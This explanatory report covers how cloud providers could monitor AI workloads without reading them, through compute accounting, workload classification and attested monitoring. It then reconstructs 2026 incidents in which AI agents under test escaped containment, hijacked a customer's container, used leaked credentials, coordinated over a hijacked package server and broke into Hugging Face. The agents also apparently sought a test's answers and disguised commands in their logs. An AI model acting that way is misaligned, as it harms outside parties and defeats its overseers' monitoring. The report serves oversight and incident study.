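
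### Microsoft investigates a customer without reading its data

In 2025 Microsoft had to find out whether one of its customers, Israel's Ministry of Defense, was breaking Microsoft's rules, and it had to do so without opening the ministry's files. Microsoft knew whom to contact and had no autonomous agent to trace, so the only difficulty was learning what the ministry was doing.

In May, Microsoft (2025) responded to concerns from employees and the public about reports that the Israeli military was using its Azure cloud and AI technology to target civilians in Gaza. The company and an outside firm it hired interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents, and found no evidence that the technology had harmed people or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or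 what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August the Guardian reported allegations that a military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. Nine days later the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consultancy, because the report contained "additional and precise allegations".

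On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had not accessed the ministry's content at any point. Investigators had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) went further than Smith's wording and reported that the review had found the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance.

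Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. A provider's records can show how much storage a customer uses, where it is, and which AI services the customer pays for, but not whether the files contain phone calls. The May review had also relied on documents and interviews and had found nothing, so the records seem to have become useful once someone outside had said what to look for.

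Microsoft's ignorance may have been partly organisational. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* relays a Guardian report that Microsoft employees worked closely with Israeli military contractors, some of them daily, on the security design of a separate environment for the unit. Microsoft's statements do not confirm this. If the report is right, some employees knew how the system was built, though not necessarily what was in it, and the first review found no violation despite whatever they knew.

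Microsoft's later changes are at least consistent with such a gap. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the factual findings unchanged. It announced closer review of national-security contracts before signing, a review of how the company manages security clearances in some countries, clearer guidance for staff, periodic reviews of its acceptable-use policies, and more ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous channel. Nobody had examined the stored data. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* criticises that omission and the report's failure to mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

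Microsoft announced seven weeks after the Guardian's article that it had disabled the services. The alleged system had been running since 2022. Microsoft also cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Disabling the services ended Microsoft's part in the activity but could not stop the ministry from continuing it elsewhere.

### What the ignorance protects

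Customers have good reasons to object to hosts looking inside the machines they rent. Many cloud providers also sell AI models and business software, so a company that rents from one may be renting from a competitor. A model's weights can also be worth more than the machines they run on. Even the joinery's sandbox holds passwords and the prices its suppliers charge. If the host can't see these, the joinery doesn't have to trust a company it may never have heard of.

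Insiders are also a danger. A large provider has thousands of employees and contractors, and one dishonest person with access to customer memory could steal from many customers at once. A technician who knows only the rack number, or an intruder who steals that technician's login, can break a machine but would struggle to pick out a particular customer's.

Governments can order a company to hand over the data it holds, and the company may have to comply even if it promised not to read customer data. A host without the keys has nothing readable to hand over, which may be the best reason for a newspaper or a human-rights group to pay for confidential computing. Physical attacks can still defeat this protection, but they require an operation inside the data centre rather than a letter to the provider's lawyers.

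Customers benefit, but they are not always the people most in need of privacy. In the Israeli case, Microsoft's commitment shielded the files of a military unit accused of recording other people's calls. The people whose calls were allegedly in those files had no contract with Microsoft and no say in whether anyone looked. The shop with the hinge problem is in a similar position, though with much less at stake.

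Most of these arguments concern the content of a workload. They are weaker against a host that only records who answers for the workload, because a technician could telephone the joinery without knowing what its agent buys. But a dissident group may care more about hiding the fact that it rents a server than about hiding anything on it, so the privacy objection to monitoring duties does not disappear when the host has to record only a name and a phone number.

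## What can a provider infer about a workload without reading it?

A cloud provider's billing records show which machines a customer rented and for how long, and its monitoring shows how much power they drew and how much data passed between them. The provider can collect all of this without opening the customer's files. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that such data are enough to estimate how much computing a workload did (compute accounting) and roughly what kind of work it was (workload classification). The paper focuses on the largest AI models, and both methods work best on customers who rent thousands of AI chips.

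### Counting operations

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, usually the multiplication or addition of two numbers. A provider can estimate a customer's total with one line of arithmetic:

FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chip achieves. It is well below 100% even on a busy chip, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data.

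An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and runs them at 40% utilisation uses 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million × 1,000, or about 10^24 FLOP. A single server with eight H100s, running for one day at the same utilisation, uses 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 × 8, or about 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

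The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP until a later order revoked it in January 2025.

| Rental | Estimated FLOP | Share of the EU threshold | Share of the revoked US threshold | Time needed to reach the EU threshold |
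|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for 30 days | 10^24 | One tenth | One hundredth | About ten months |
| One eight-chip server for a day | 3 × 10^20 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in a million | About a century |

Both thresholds apply to the computing used to train one model. A customer who used the 1,000 chips to answer the public's questions for ten months would reach the same total without crossing either threshold.

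The answer also depends on which peak speed the formula uses. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the round peak used here, the same cluster comes to 1.6 × 10^26, so they presumably assumed a slower chip. The choice of peak speed alone can therefore change an estimate by more than half, which matters little for the eight-chip server but could matter a lot for a customer near the threshold.

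A provider that estimates the number of operations from the bill alone has to assume the chips' utilisation, but it can get a better estimate by measuring it. AI chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, and the flow of data to and from their memory gives another estimate. Power is a cruder guide because, although a chip draws much more when working than when idle, the increase isn't proportional to the work. These measurements don't show whether all the operations belonged to one job. The customer may have trained one large model, trained ten small ones, or served a model to users, so the total is an upper limit for any single workload.

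The count would still be useful as a check on developers' own figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, American and British approaches have all relied on those figures, and none has established an independent technical way to verify them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes audits that would add up the FLOP a cloud provider supplied to each customer, using allocation logs, bills and usage records. Avellar and Grunewald think such audits could begin within about a year, and rate them as moderately effective and relatively invasive. They add that providers would probably have to share information about customers who use more than one provider, since each can count only its own machines.

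Ansari classes billing records as deployable now. By contrast, Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant meters inside the chip, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that.

### Telling training from serving

A provider that knows the total may also want to know what it was used for. Training a model and serving it (running the finished model to answer requests) use the same chips but leave different traces. In training, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, so power draw and utilisation stay high and fairly constant. The chips constantly exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send little to the internet. When a model is being served, activity varies with when people send requests, and traffic with the outside world never stops for long. Memory use can also help distinguish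 the two, because a served model has to read its weights again for each piece of text it generates. Its chips therefore tend to be limited by memory speed, whereas training does more arithmetic each time the weights are read.

The simplest way for a provider to classify a workload is by what the customer ordered. Someone who rents tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network is much more likely to be training a large model than someone who rents eight. Heim and colleagues would use the order to set aside the vast majority of workloads, then compare the remaining customers' declarations with measurements from the machines. In six interviews, commercial cloud providers said they often already collect such measurements to improve their service. Colocation providers are less able to make this comparison, since most of them meter power but do not collect utilisation data.

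The most encouraging experiment used a public dataset of measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips in the MIT Supercloud, a research computer. Classifiers trained on it reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, or basic designs. Ansari reports this result as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, a stronger claim than Heim and colleagues make. Recognising a model's architecture is a different task from telling whether someone is training or serving the model. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on various high-performance workloads, in some cases using only power draw.

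Heim and colleagues doubt that these results would hold in a commercial data centre. Most of the data behind the results came from jobs the researchers ran themselves, so the software was probably more uniform than that of real customers. The researchers also used few types and sizes of machine.

Even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider classifies 10,000 workloads a month and ten are large training runs, it will flag about 500 workloads that aren't large training runs along with the nine or ten that are, and it will have to contact all of those customers. Filtering by size first removes most of the false alarms, but the provider then can't see what small customers are doing.

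Power use alone is weaker evidence. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kWh a day for training BLOOM, a large language model, which is an average of 150 kW. A climate simulation or a financial model can draw power in much the same way, and Ansari knows of no published study that measures how often a power-based method would raise a false alarm. Workload classification as a whole is rated "currently deployable", but only where customers cooperate.

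### Checking a machine from outside

A provider that runs its own monitoring software can read how busy its chips are. A landlord or a regulator usually can't, and has to rely on what the operator reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could tell how busy a chip is by giving it a puzzle and timing the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should come late.

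They tried four kinds of puzzle on two Nvidia chips, the T4 and the much more powerful H100. One requires the chip to search for a number that meets a condition, making many attempts in parallel. Another consists of steps that must be done in order, and a third consists of the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work in AI. On a T4, the search puzzle took longer when a small language model ran alongside it, and longer still with a larger model that occupied about 9 GB of memory. The matrix puzzle slowed similarly on the H100.

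The remaining test concerned memory. Monfared and colleagues placed a 60 GB block of random data in the H100's memory and then, at unpredictable moments, asked for a calculation that depended on it. The answer arrived more than 350 milliseconds sooner when the block was in the H100's memory than when the chip had to fetch the data from the host computer. When they then loaded a language model too large to fit beside the block, part of the block spilled into the host's memory and the answers slowed visibly.

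These clear differences show only that something is using the chip. The competing workloads were language models in use, and the experiment did not compare training with serving. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold at which a chip counts as busy and give no rates of false alarms or missed cases. The three puzzles that run continuously also raised power consumption and competed with the customer's model for the chip. The memory test hardly slowed the model, but it reserves 60 GB that the customer is presumably paying for.

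*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every connection between an AI data centre and the outside world, rather than monitoring the chips. The device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data, and send only the hashes to an auditor, while the operator kept the data. The auditor could later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the operator's declared work without showing the data to the auditor.

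The auditor would only have to check a random sample of records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching the operator, however much traffic there is.

Nobody has yet shown that this design works at full scale. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They point to existing network equipment that handles such speeds and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their proposal would preserve evidence for somebody else to interpret, without classifying workloads itself, and the operator would have to store everything it had hashed for as long as the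 rules required.

### Approved software that reports a few facts

Instead of inferring what a workload is from its power bill, a provider could ask the machine. Attested monitoring combines confidential computing, which hides a workload from the host, with attestation, which identifies the software that is running:

1. The customer and whoever wants the information agree on a monitoring program and on the facts it may disclose.
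2. The machine loads the program into a protected environment and attests to it, and the recipient checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
3. The customer's work passes through the program, which reports the agreed facts and keeps the rest encrypted.

The facts might be the amount of computing used, the identity of the model, or whether the customer ran a required safety test. These would add to what the host can already see from outside. Heim and colleagues think details like the choice of training data can't be verified today without looking at the customer's code or data, and they hope this technique could change that. As of 2024, it had not been fully validated in commercial use.

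Gloria Z (2026) is more hopeful in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company, Tinfoil, already run protected AI services designed to prove to users that the company cannot read their data. A user's device checks the signed statement before sending anything, and an auditor would do nearly the same. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to build much of what monitoring needs, but less reason to add a program that reports on their customers.

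Besides the encryption that confidential computing provides, each chip, including the GPU, needs its own secret key and a record of everything loaded since it was switched on. The largest models do not fit into a single protected environment, so the protection has to cover several machines. Everyone involved also has to trust the manufacturer, because it is very hard to inspect a finished chip and confirm that it works as designed. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem.

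A fingerprint proves that a particular program is running, but someone must also have read the program to know what it reports. The hardware will produce an equally valid attestation for a program that sends everything to another server.

One of Gloria Z's examples closely resembles the joinery's arrangement. A user runs a bot in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud and checks that it is exactly the software he chose. The bot's decisions come from a Claude model, so its prompts leave the protected environment for Anthropic, which can read them. A monitor on the bot's machine covers the bot but provides no reliable information about how Anthropic handles the text.

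### The purchasing agent under measurement

On the night of the four hundred boxes of hinges, the joinery's sandbox has no AI chip, so the formula gives a result of zero. An auditor could count the ordinary processors' operations instead, but couldn't tell the sandbox's operations from those of the other small programs on the same computer. Under the procedure Heim and colleagues suggest, nobody would examine the sandbox, because the size filter is meant to exclude such small workloads.

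The model runs on many chips, but hardly any of their work is for the joinery. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip in a large serving cluster produces 2,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). Even if the agent used a million tokens on an unusually difficult night, that would take 500 seconds of one chip's time. At 40% utilisation, this is about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or one fifty-millionth of the EU threshold, which would not apply to this work anyway.

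The same chips process requests from many customers at once, so a power meter cannot show which part of the load came from the joinery. The model provider can identify the joinery's share because it charges by the token and keeps an account for each customer. The cloud provider that rents it the chips sees one very large tenant serving a model.

| Method | What it would show under the sandbox | What it would show under the model |
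|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | No AI chips to count | A total for all the model provider's customers together |
| Workload classification | A small, ordinary program | A large model answering requests |
| Timing and memory tests | Nothing, since they test AI chips | Chips in use |
| Traffic hashes | A way to check encrypted traffic later, if someone kept the data and the keys | A way to check later which text went in and out |
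| Attested monitoring | Whatever the approved program reports, such as the number of orders attempted | Whatever the approved program reports, such as which model ran |

All of these readings could be accurate, and the shop's website would still be down.

### Purpose, permissions and owner

The measurements come from a way of regulating AI that uses the amount of training to estimate how capable, and so how dangerous, a model is. They were not meant to catch an agent like this one. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that this approach works less well as more of a system's ability comes from outside the model. A model can do better with more computing time for each answer, with tools, or with access to something its developer never had, such as classified data.

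Their clearest example of tools is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent built on a language model to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. The tools added nothing to the model's training FLOP count. Goemans and colleagues argue a position and mostly collect other people's results, so they do not establish how much recent progress came from such additions. They expect rules about models to remain useful alongside rules about systems, agents and cloud services.

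The argument about tools matters most for a host because tools come with permissions. Two copies of the purchasing agent could run in identical sandboxes, one with a spending limit of $500 and the other with a limit of $50,000. They would use the same processors, memory and model, and send the same sort of traffic to the same sort of shop. They would differ by one line in a settings file, but the second agent could lose a hundred times as much money on a single order.

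An attested program could report that line if everyone agreed to let it. Purpose is harder to establish because no instrument measures it. The joinery would have to write down what the agent is for. The chip could then confirm that this description was the one loaded, but not that it was true or that the agent was following it.

The amount of computing a customer rents occasionally hints at what it is for. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing customers' declared use of computing with their line of business, though they rate the method's effectiveness as low. A provider would certainly have reason to question a joinery that rented 1,000 H100s, but a joinery renting a sandbox for a few cents an hour would not stand out. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that some of the most worrying uses of AI, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing, so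 a small total does not prove that a workload is harmless.

Rules aimed at the use of models seem better placed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the hardware study, sorts twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI when it is used, and finds that fifteen use technology already in commercial production. Ansari alone assigned the ratings, and a second rater checked seven of them, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on the other two. An "in production" rating means that the technology exists, but not that it is a complete safeguard. The favourable ratings also assume that the company serving the model cooperates and that the user has modest skills.

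Ansari observes that the training thresholds in the EU, American and British schemes do not cover how a model is used. Extending cloud providers' duties to cover use would be awkward, because a training run belongs to one large customer for weeks, whereas a served model receives many small requests, often written by other programs. Checking each request also intrudes much more on users' privacy than checking a training run. In the joinery's case, the model provider would have to read the agent's shopping requests, even though it has no control over the sandbox.

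None of the methods identifies the owner either. A FLOP total can be tied only to an account, which belongs to the platform on the machines running the sandbox and to the model provider on the machines running the model. Even with a precise measurement, the provider would still need the next company's customer records to find the joinery.

The most useful measurement on the night of the hinges would be much simpler, a count of how often each sandbox contacts the same website. Several thousand attempts in a few hours is odd for almost any small business, and the platform can notice that without a FLOP total or a classifier.

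## How long did it take to find the owner when agents caused harm?

Counting a sandbox's requests could have stopped the hinge agent, but the shop still would not have known whose agent it was. In 2026 several organisations had the same problem, with far more at stake. The best-documented case is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other people to use. The attack ended on 13 July, but nobody worked out that the agents belonged to OpenAI until seven days later.

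In most of the known cases, a company was training or testing the agents, and they escaped the environment meant to contain them. How long it took to find the owner depends on when you start counting, because harm begins before anyone notices it. The owner may recognise its own agent later still, and the injured party may not hear about it until some time after that. An owner that finds out late has a different problem from one that finds out early and says nothing, even if the victim waits equally long.

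### Who knew what, day by day

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to find and exploit flaws in software, on its own research computers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Before reaching Hugging Face, the agents took over a customer's program on Modal, the container platform described earlier, and used it as their base.

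The four relevant parties are therefore OpenAI, which owned the system; Modal, which operated the platform; Modal's customer; and Hugging Face, the victim. The table relies mainly on the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) for what Hugging Face knew on 16 July.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Modal and its customer |
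|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 7 July | Gets two alerts about its own test, repairs the damage, resumes testing | Not yet under attack | Not yet involved |
| 9 to 13 July | Holds records of the attack but does not know about it | Detects the intrusion and shuts the agents out | Agents run commands in the customer's container; unclear when either noticed |
| 16 July | Has not connected its agents with the attack | Announces that autonomous agents broke in; knows neither the model nor the owner | Unclear |
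| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected | Hears from the owner without knowing it | Unclear |
| 19 July | Gets another alert, traces it to ExploitGym, starts stopping the test | No change | Unclear |
| 20 July | Recognises the agents as its own and tells Hugging Face | Learns whose agents they were | Unclear |
| 21 July | Tells the public | Works with OpenAI on the investigation | Unclear |
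| 28 July | Says the agents used four accounts on four services | Has published a detailed timeline | Modal confirms its customer's part; the customer stays unnamed |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had reasons to watch its agents before they harmed Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

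The agents then overloaded the server that supplied them with software packages, and it failed late on 4 July. The resulting alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt version into service. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

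OpenAI knew the agents were its own, and its on-call staff could identify the test within hours, which no outside host could have done. But OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand at the time how much the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. It also accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

OpenAI did promptly notify one outsider, JFrog, which makes the software. It reported the flaw on 6 July, a day after finding the compromised server. Security teams have a long-standing custom of reporting flaws privately to the software's maker. There was no comparable custom for warning strangers that an agent with a record of breaking out was about to resume work, and OpenAI would hardly have known whom to warn at that point.

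Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) also reports that monitoring systems were disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters heard this from one unnamed person and could not link the disconnections to the July attack.

### From the break-in to a name

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that serve its users, early on Saturday 11 July. The last action Hugging Face could recover was on the afternoon of Monday 13 July. Dubach, a blogger who worked through the company's timeline, says the company cut off access that same day.

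Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals. The company announced on Thursday 16 July that this had happened "earlier this week". It also said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That may mean a signal had waited over the weekend, although Hugging Face does not say so.

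By Thursday, Hugging Face could say that an autonomous system had carried out the whole intrusion, using many short-lived sandboxes, and that the system looked as if it had been built for security research. The company did not know which model was making the decisions. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards broken and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) equally possible. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement (the FBI, according to Reuters' sources).

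During its investigation, Hugging Face first gave the attack records to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the records because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would normally take days, so the refusals probably don't explain much of the week's delay.

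Published accounts give different dates for the first contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gives 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which outlines a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, lists the contact under 16 July. Reuters, citing Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people, reported that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. OpenAI said the Reuters article contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

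The written report is later and more exact than notes on a talk, so 17 July is the better date for first contact. Reuters' date can still be right for the first conversation about OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had read about the break-in and asked on 17 July, as any worried customer might, whether it had lost any data. That enquiry may never have reached Wolf.

Two days after the announcement, which had not led OpenAI to the test, one of the company's monitoring tools flagged unusual requests involving the package server at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Staff linked the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face, but they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left in an outside storage account. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced.

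Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. From these three matches, the two companies could conclude that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) likewise says that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

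Luck played a large part in this. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says contributed nothing to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked those systems that Sunday, the investigation that produced the match would not have started when it did. Hugging Face might have identified the server name by itself, or OpenAI might have reviewed its tests after reading the announcement, but neither happened in the first three days after the announcement.

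Some of the owner's systems kept running after the owner was found. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down by 23 July. It then found that another version of the model was still receiving a little traffic, and shut that version down on 29 July.

Most of the dates on OpenAI's side come from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company investigated or check the claims in its report. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI's side engaged them. The most important date, 20 July, is better supported because Wolf and Reuters' other sources gave nearly the same date before OpenAI's report appeared. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* also includes Hugging Face's statement that it learned who was responsible only that week.

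Besides causing delay, not knowing who owns an agent creates a risk that a government might act on a wrong guess. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and predicts an international crisis. For a week, nobody at Hugging Face could have ruled out that the model was Chinese.

### Modal and the customer nobody named

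Hugging Face protected itself without knowing who owned the agents, by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. But the agents had also used other people's machines and accounts, and those people depended on someone to tell them about it.

Modal's part became public a week after OpenAI's. Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July and described the agents' base as a sandbox on an outside provider's infrastructure. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports that neither that account nor OpenAI's update the next day originally named the provider. Reuters identified it as Modal, and Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed this the same day. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), he explains that a customer had left open an address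 that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes.

The agents had first run commands there on 9 July, 19 days earlier. (Dubach reads Hugging Face's timeline as showing that they gained full control at about four in the morning, while OpenAI's report puts it shortly before noon.) Modal may well have known privately before 28 July. Hugging Face recovered logs from the container while stopping the intrusion, so it must have known about that machine by about 13 July. It is unclear whether anyone called Modal then, and Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* doesn't say when the company found out.

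The note does explain why a platform might not notice. The customer had built the application to compile and run code from anyone on the internet. The agents submitted code, and everything they ran stayed inside the customer's own container. Counting requests would have exposed the hinge agent, but it might not have helped much here because the application was meant to take requests from strangers. Modal insists that its platform was never compromised. Hugging Face reworded its timeline on 29 July to say so, and OpenAI's report says the same.

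The customer has still not been named. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the application had ties to CyberGym, an older test by the same University of California, Berkeley, researchers who made ExploitGym. Modal declined to comment, but OpenAI later described the application in its report as a CyberGym application. Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers, said in an interview carried by The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026) that many copies of CyberGym exist and that he didn't know who had set up this one.

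Modal can presumably identify the account holder, because the copy belongs to one of its accounts. That would not have helped Hugging Face find the attacker, even if Modal's customer records were complete and accurate. An investigator who traced the attack to the container and got the account holder's name from Modal would have reached a customer that had left access unsecured and had nothing to do with the agents.

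### What the logs gave away

Hugging Face published a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The company assembled it from the agents' logs on the Modal container and compared those logs with its own platform's records. The agents had encrypted material in their logs, but the company deciphered most of it.

These records revealed a good deal about the agents' purpose. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain ExploitGym and CyberGym problems and solutions, according to Schneier's excerpt from the timeline. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the answers to a test, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Either way, the agents' owner was probably running ExploitGym. But The Star reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Chinese company Z.AI all use it, so this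 narrowed the search without identifying the owner. Hugging Face may not have narrowed it even that far by 16 July, when it mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets".

Account records identified bystanders. On 10 July the agents found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed in a public dataset, and they used such credentials in the attack. When the agents used one of them, the log recorded an ordinary user changing a file, although that user had carelessly exposed a credential and had not attacked anyone.

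Network records were little more help in finding the owner. The Modal container relayed the agents' traffic, so its address appeared in place of OpenAI's. For part of the attack, the agents left instructions in a dataset on Hugging Face, and the machines they had taken over checked it every five seconds. Anyone watching those machines would have seen them exchange data with Hugging Face's own website. On 12 July, the agents also connected the container to Hugging Face's private network.

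The best clue to the agents' owner was the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face first saw the name, or whether an outsider would have recognised it as OpenAI's. Even a recognisable name would have proved little. The agents had already hijacked one company's container and several people's accounts, so OpenAI's server could just as easily have been another victim, as in a sense it was. To learn more, Hugging Face would have had to ask OpenAI, which would then have needed to find someone who knew what the research teams were testing.

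People at OpenAI had access to much better evidence. Its agents had turned the package server into a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, about 60% of the traffic concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who had read the board that day would have known who was breaking into Hugging Face while it was happening. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled the 311 storage areas used for the messages.

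Even these records need careful reading. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some commands so that the record showed a different command from the one they ran. The disguises were all small in scale. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Neither problem casts doubt on whose agents these were, but an owner whose agents can edit their own records may have trouble telling a victim exactly what the agents did.

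OpenAI says it has since extended the automatic monitoring of its agents' reasoning, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and to page someone at any hour for the worst cases. The company claims this system would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the planned remedies, so this claim also rests on OpenAI's word. The plan also establishes who decides about notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no time limit for this, as it does for alerts to the company's own staff.

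### Other cases, with fewer dates

The July agents also used accounts unrelated to Modal or Hugging Face. In the updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported four accounts on four services. The agents used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. A few more accounts had come up in other tests. OpenAI said on 28 July that it would "continue to notify service owners directly", so it had apparently not yet notified some services eight days after it recognised its agents. The account holders depend on the services to pass the message on. A month later, the technical report still identified the storage service only as "Organization 1".

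An earlier episode took longer to become public. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run found six exposed Hugging Face credentials, used them to create a repository, and set up a small relay program on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack. An internal team noticed some of the unauthorised internet access around that time, but the public account did not appear until 26 August, 92 days after the agents used the credentials. It is unclear when Hugging Face or the users learned of it.

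Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both acknowledged, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic made its announcement on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests dating back to April. The announcement therefore came three to four months after the earliest of these tests, although the three organisations may have heard sooner.

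Google's and Meta's models entered other companies' systems in tests that involved a contractor, Irregular. Using a contractor makes the system owner harder to identify, because it could be the contractor, the developer or both. A victim that correctly identified the model might still complain to a company that had not started the agent.

The longest measured delay before a victim heard was 84 days. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September. For the last 52 of those days, OpenAI already knew that its agents had broken into at least one other organisation. The dates don't show when OpenAI discovered the Medicare access, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow notification. The difference matters a great deal for judging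 the company, but in either case the government would have been unable to investigate during those 84 days.

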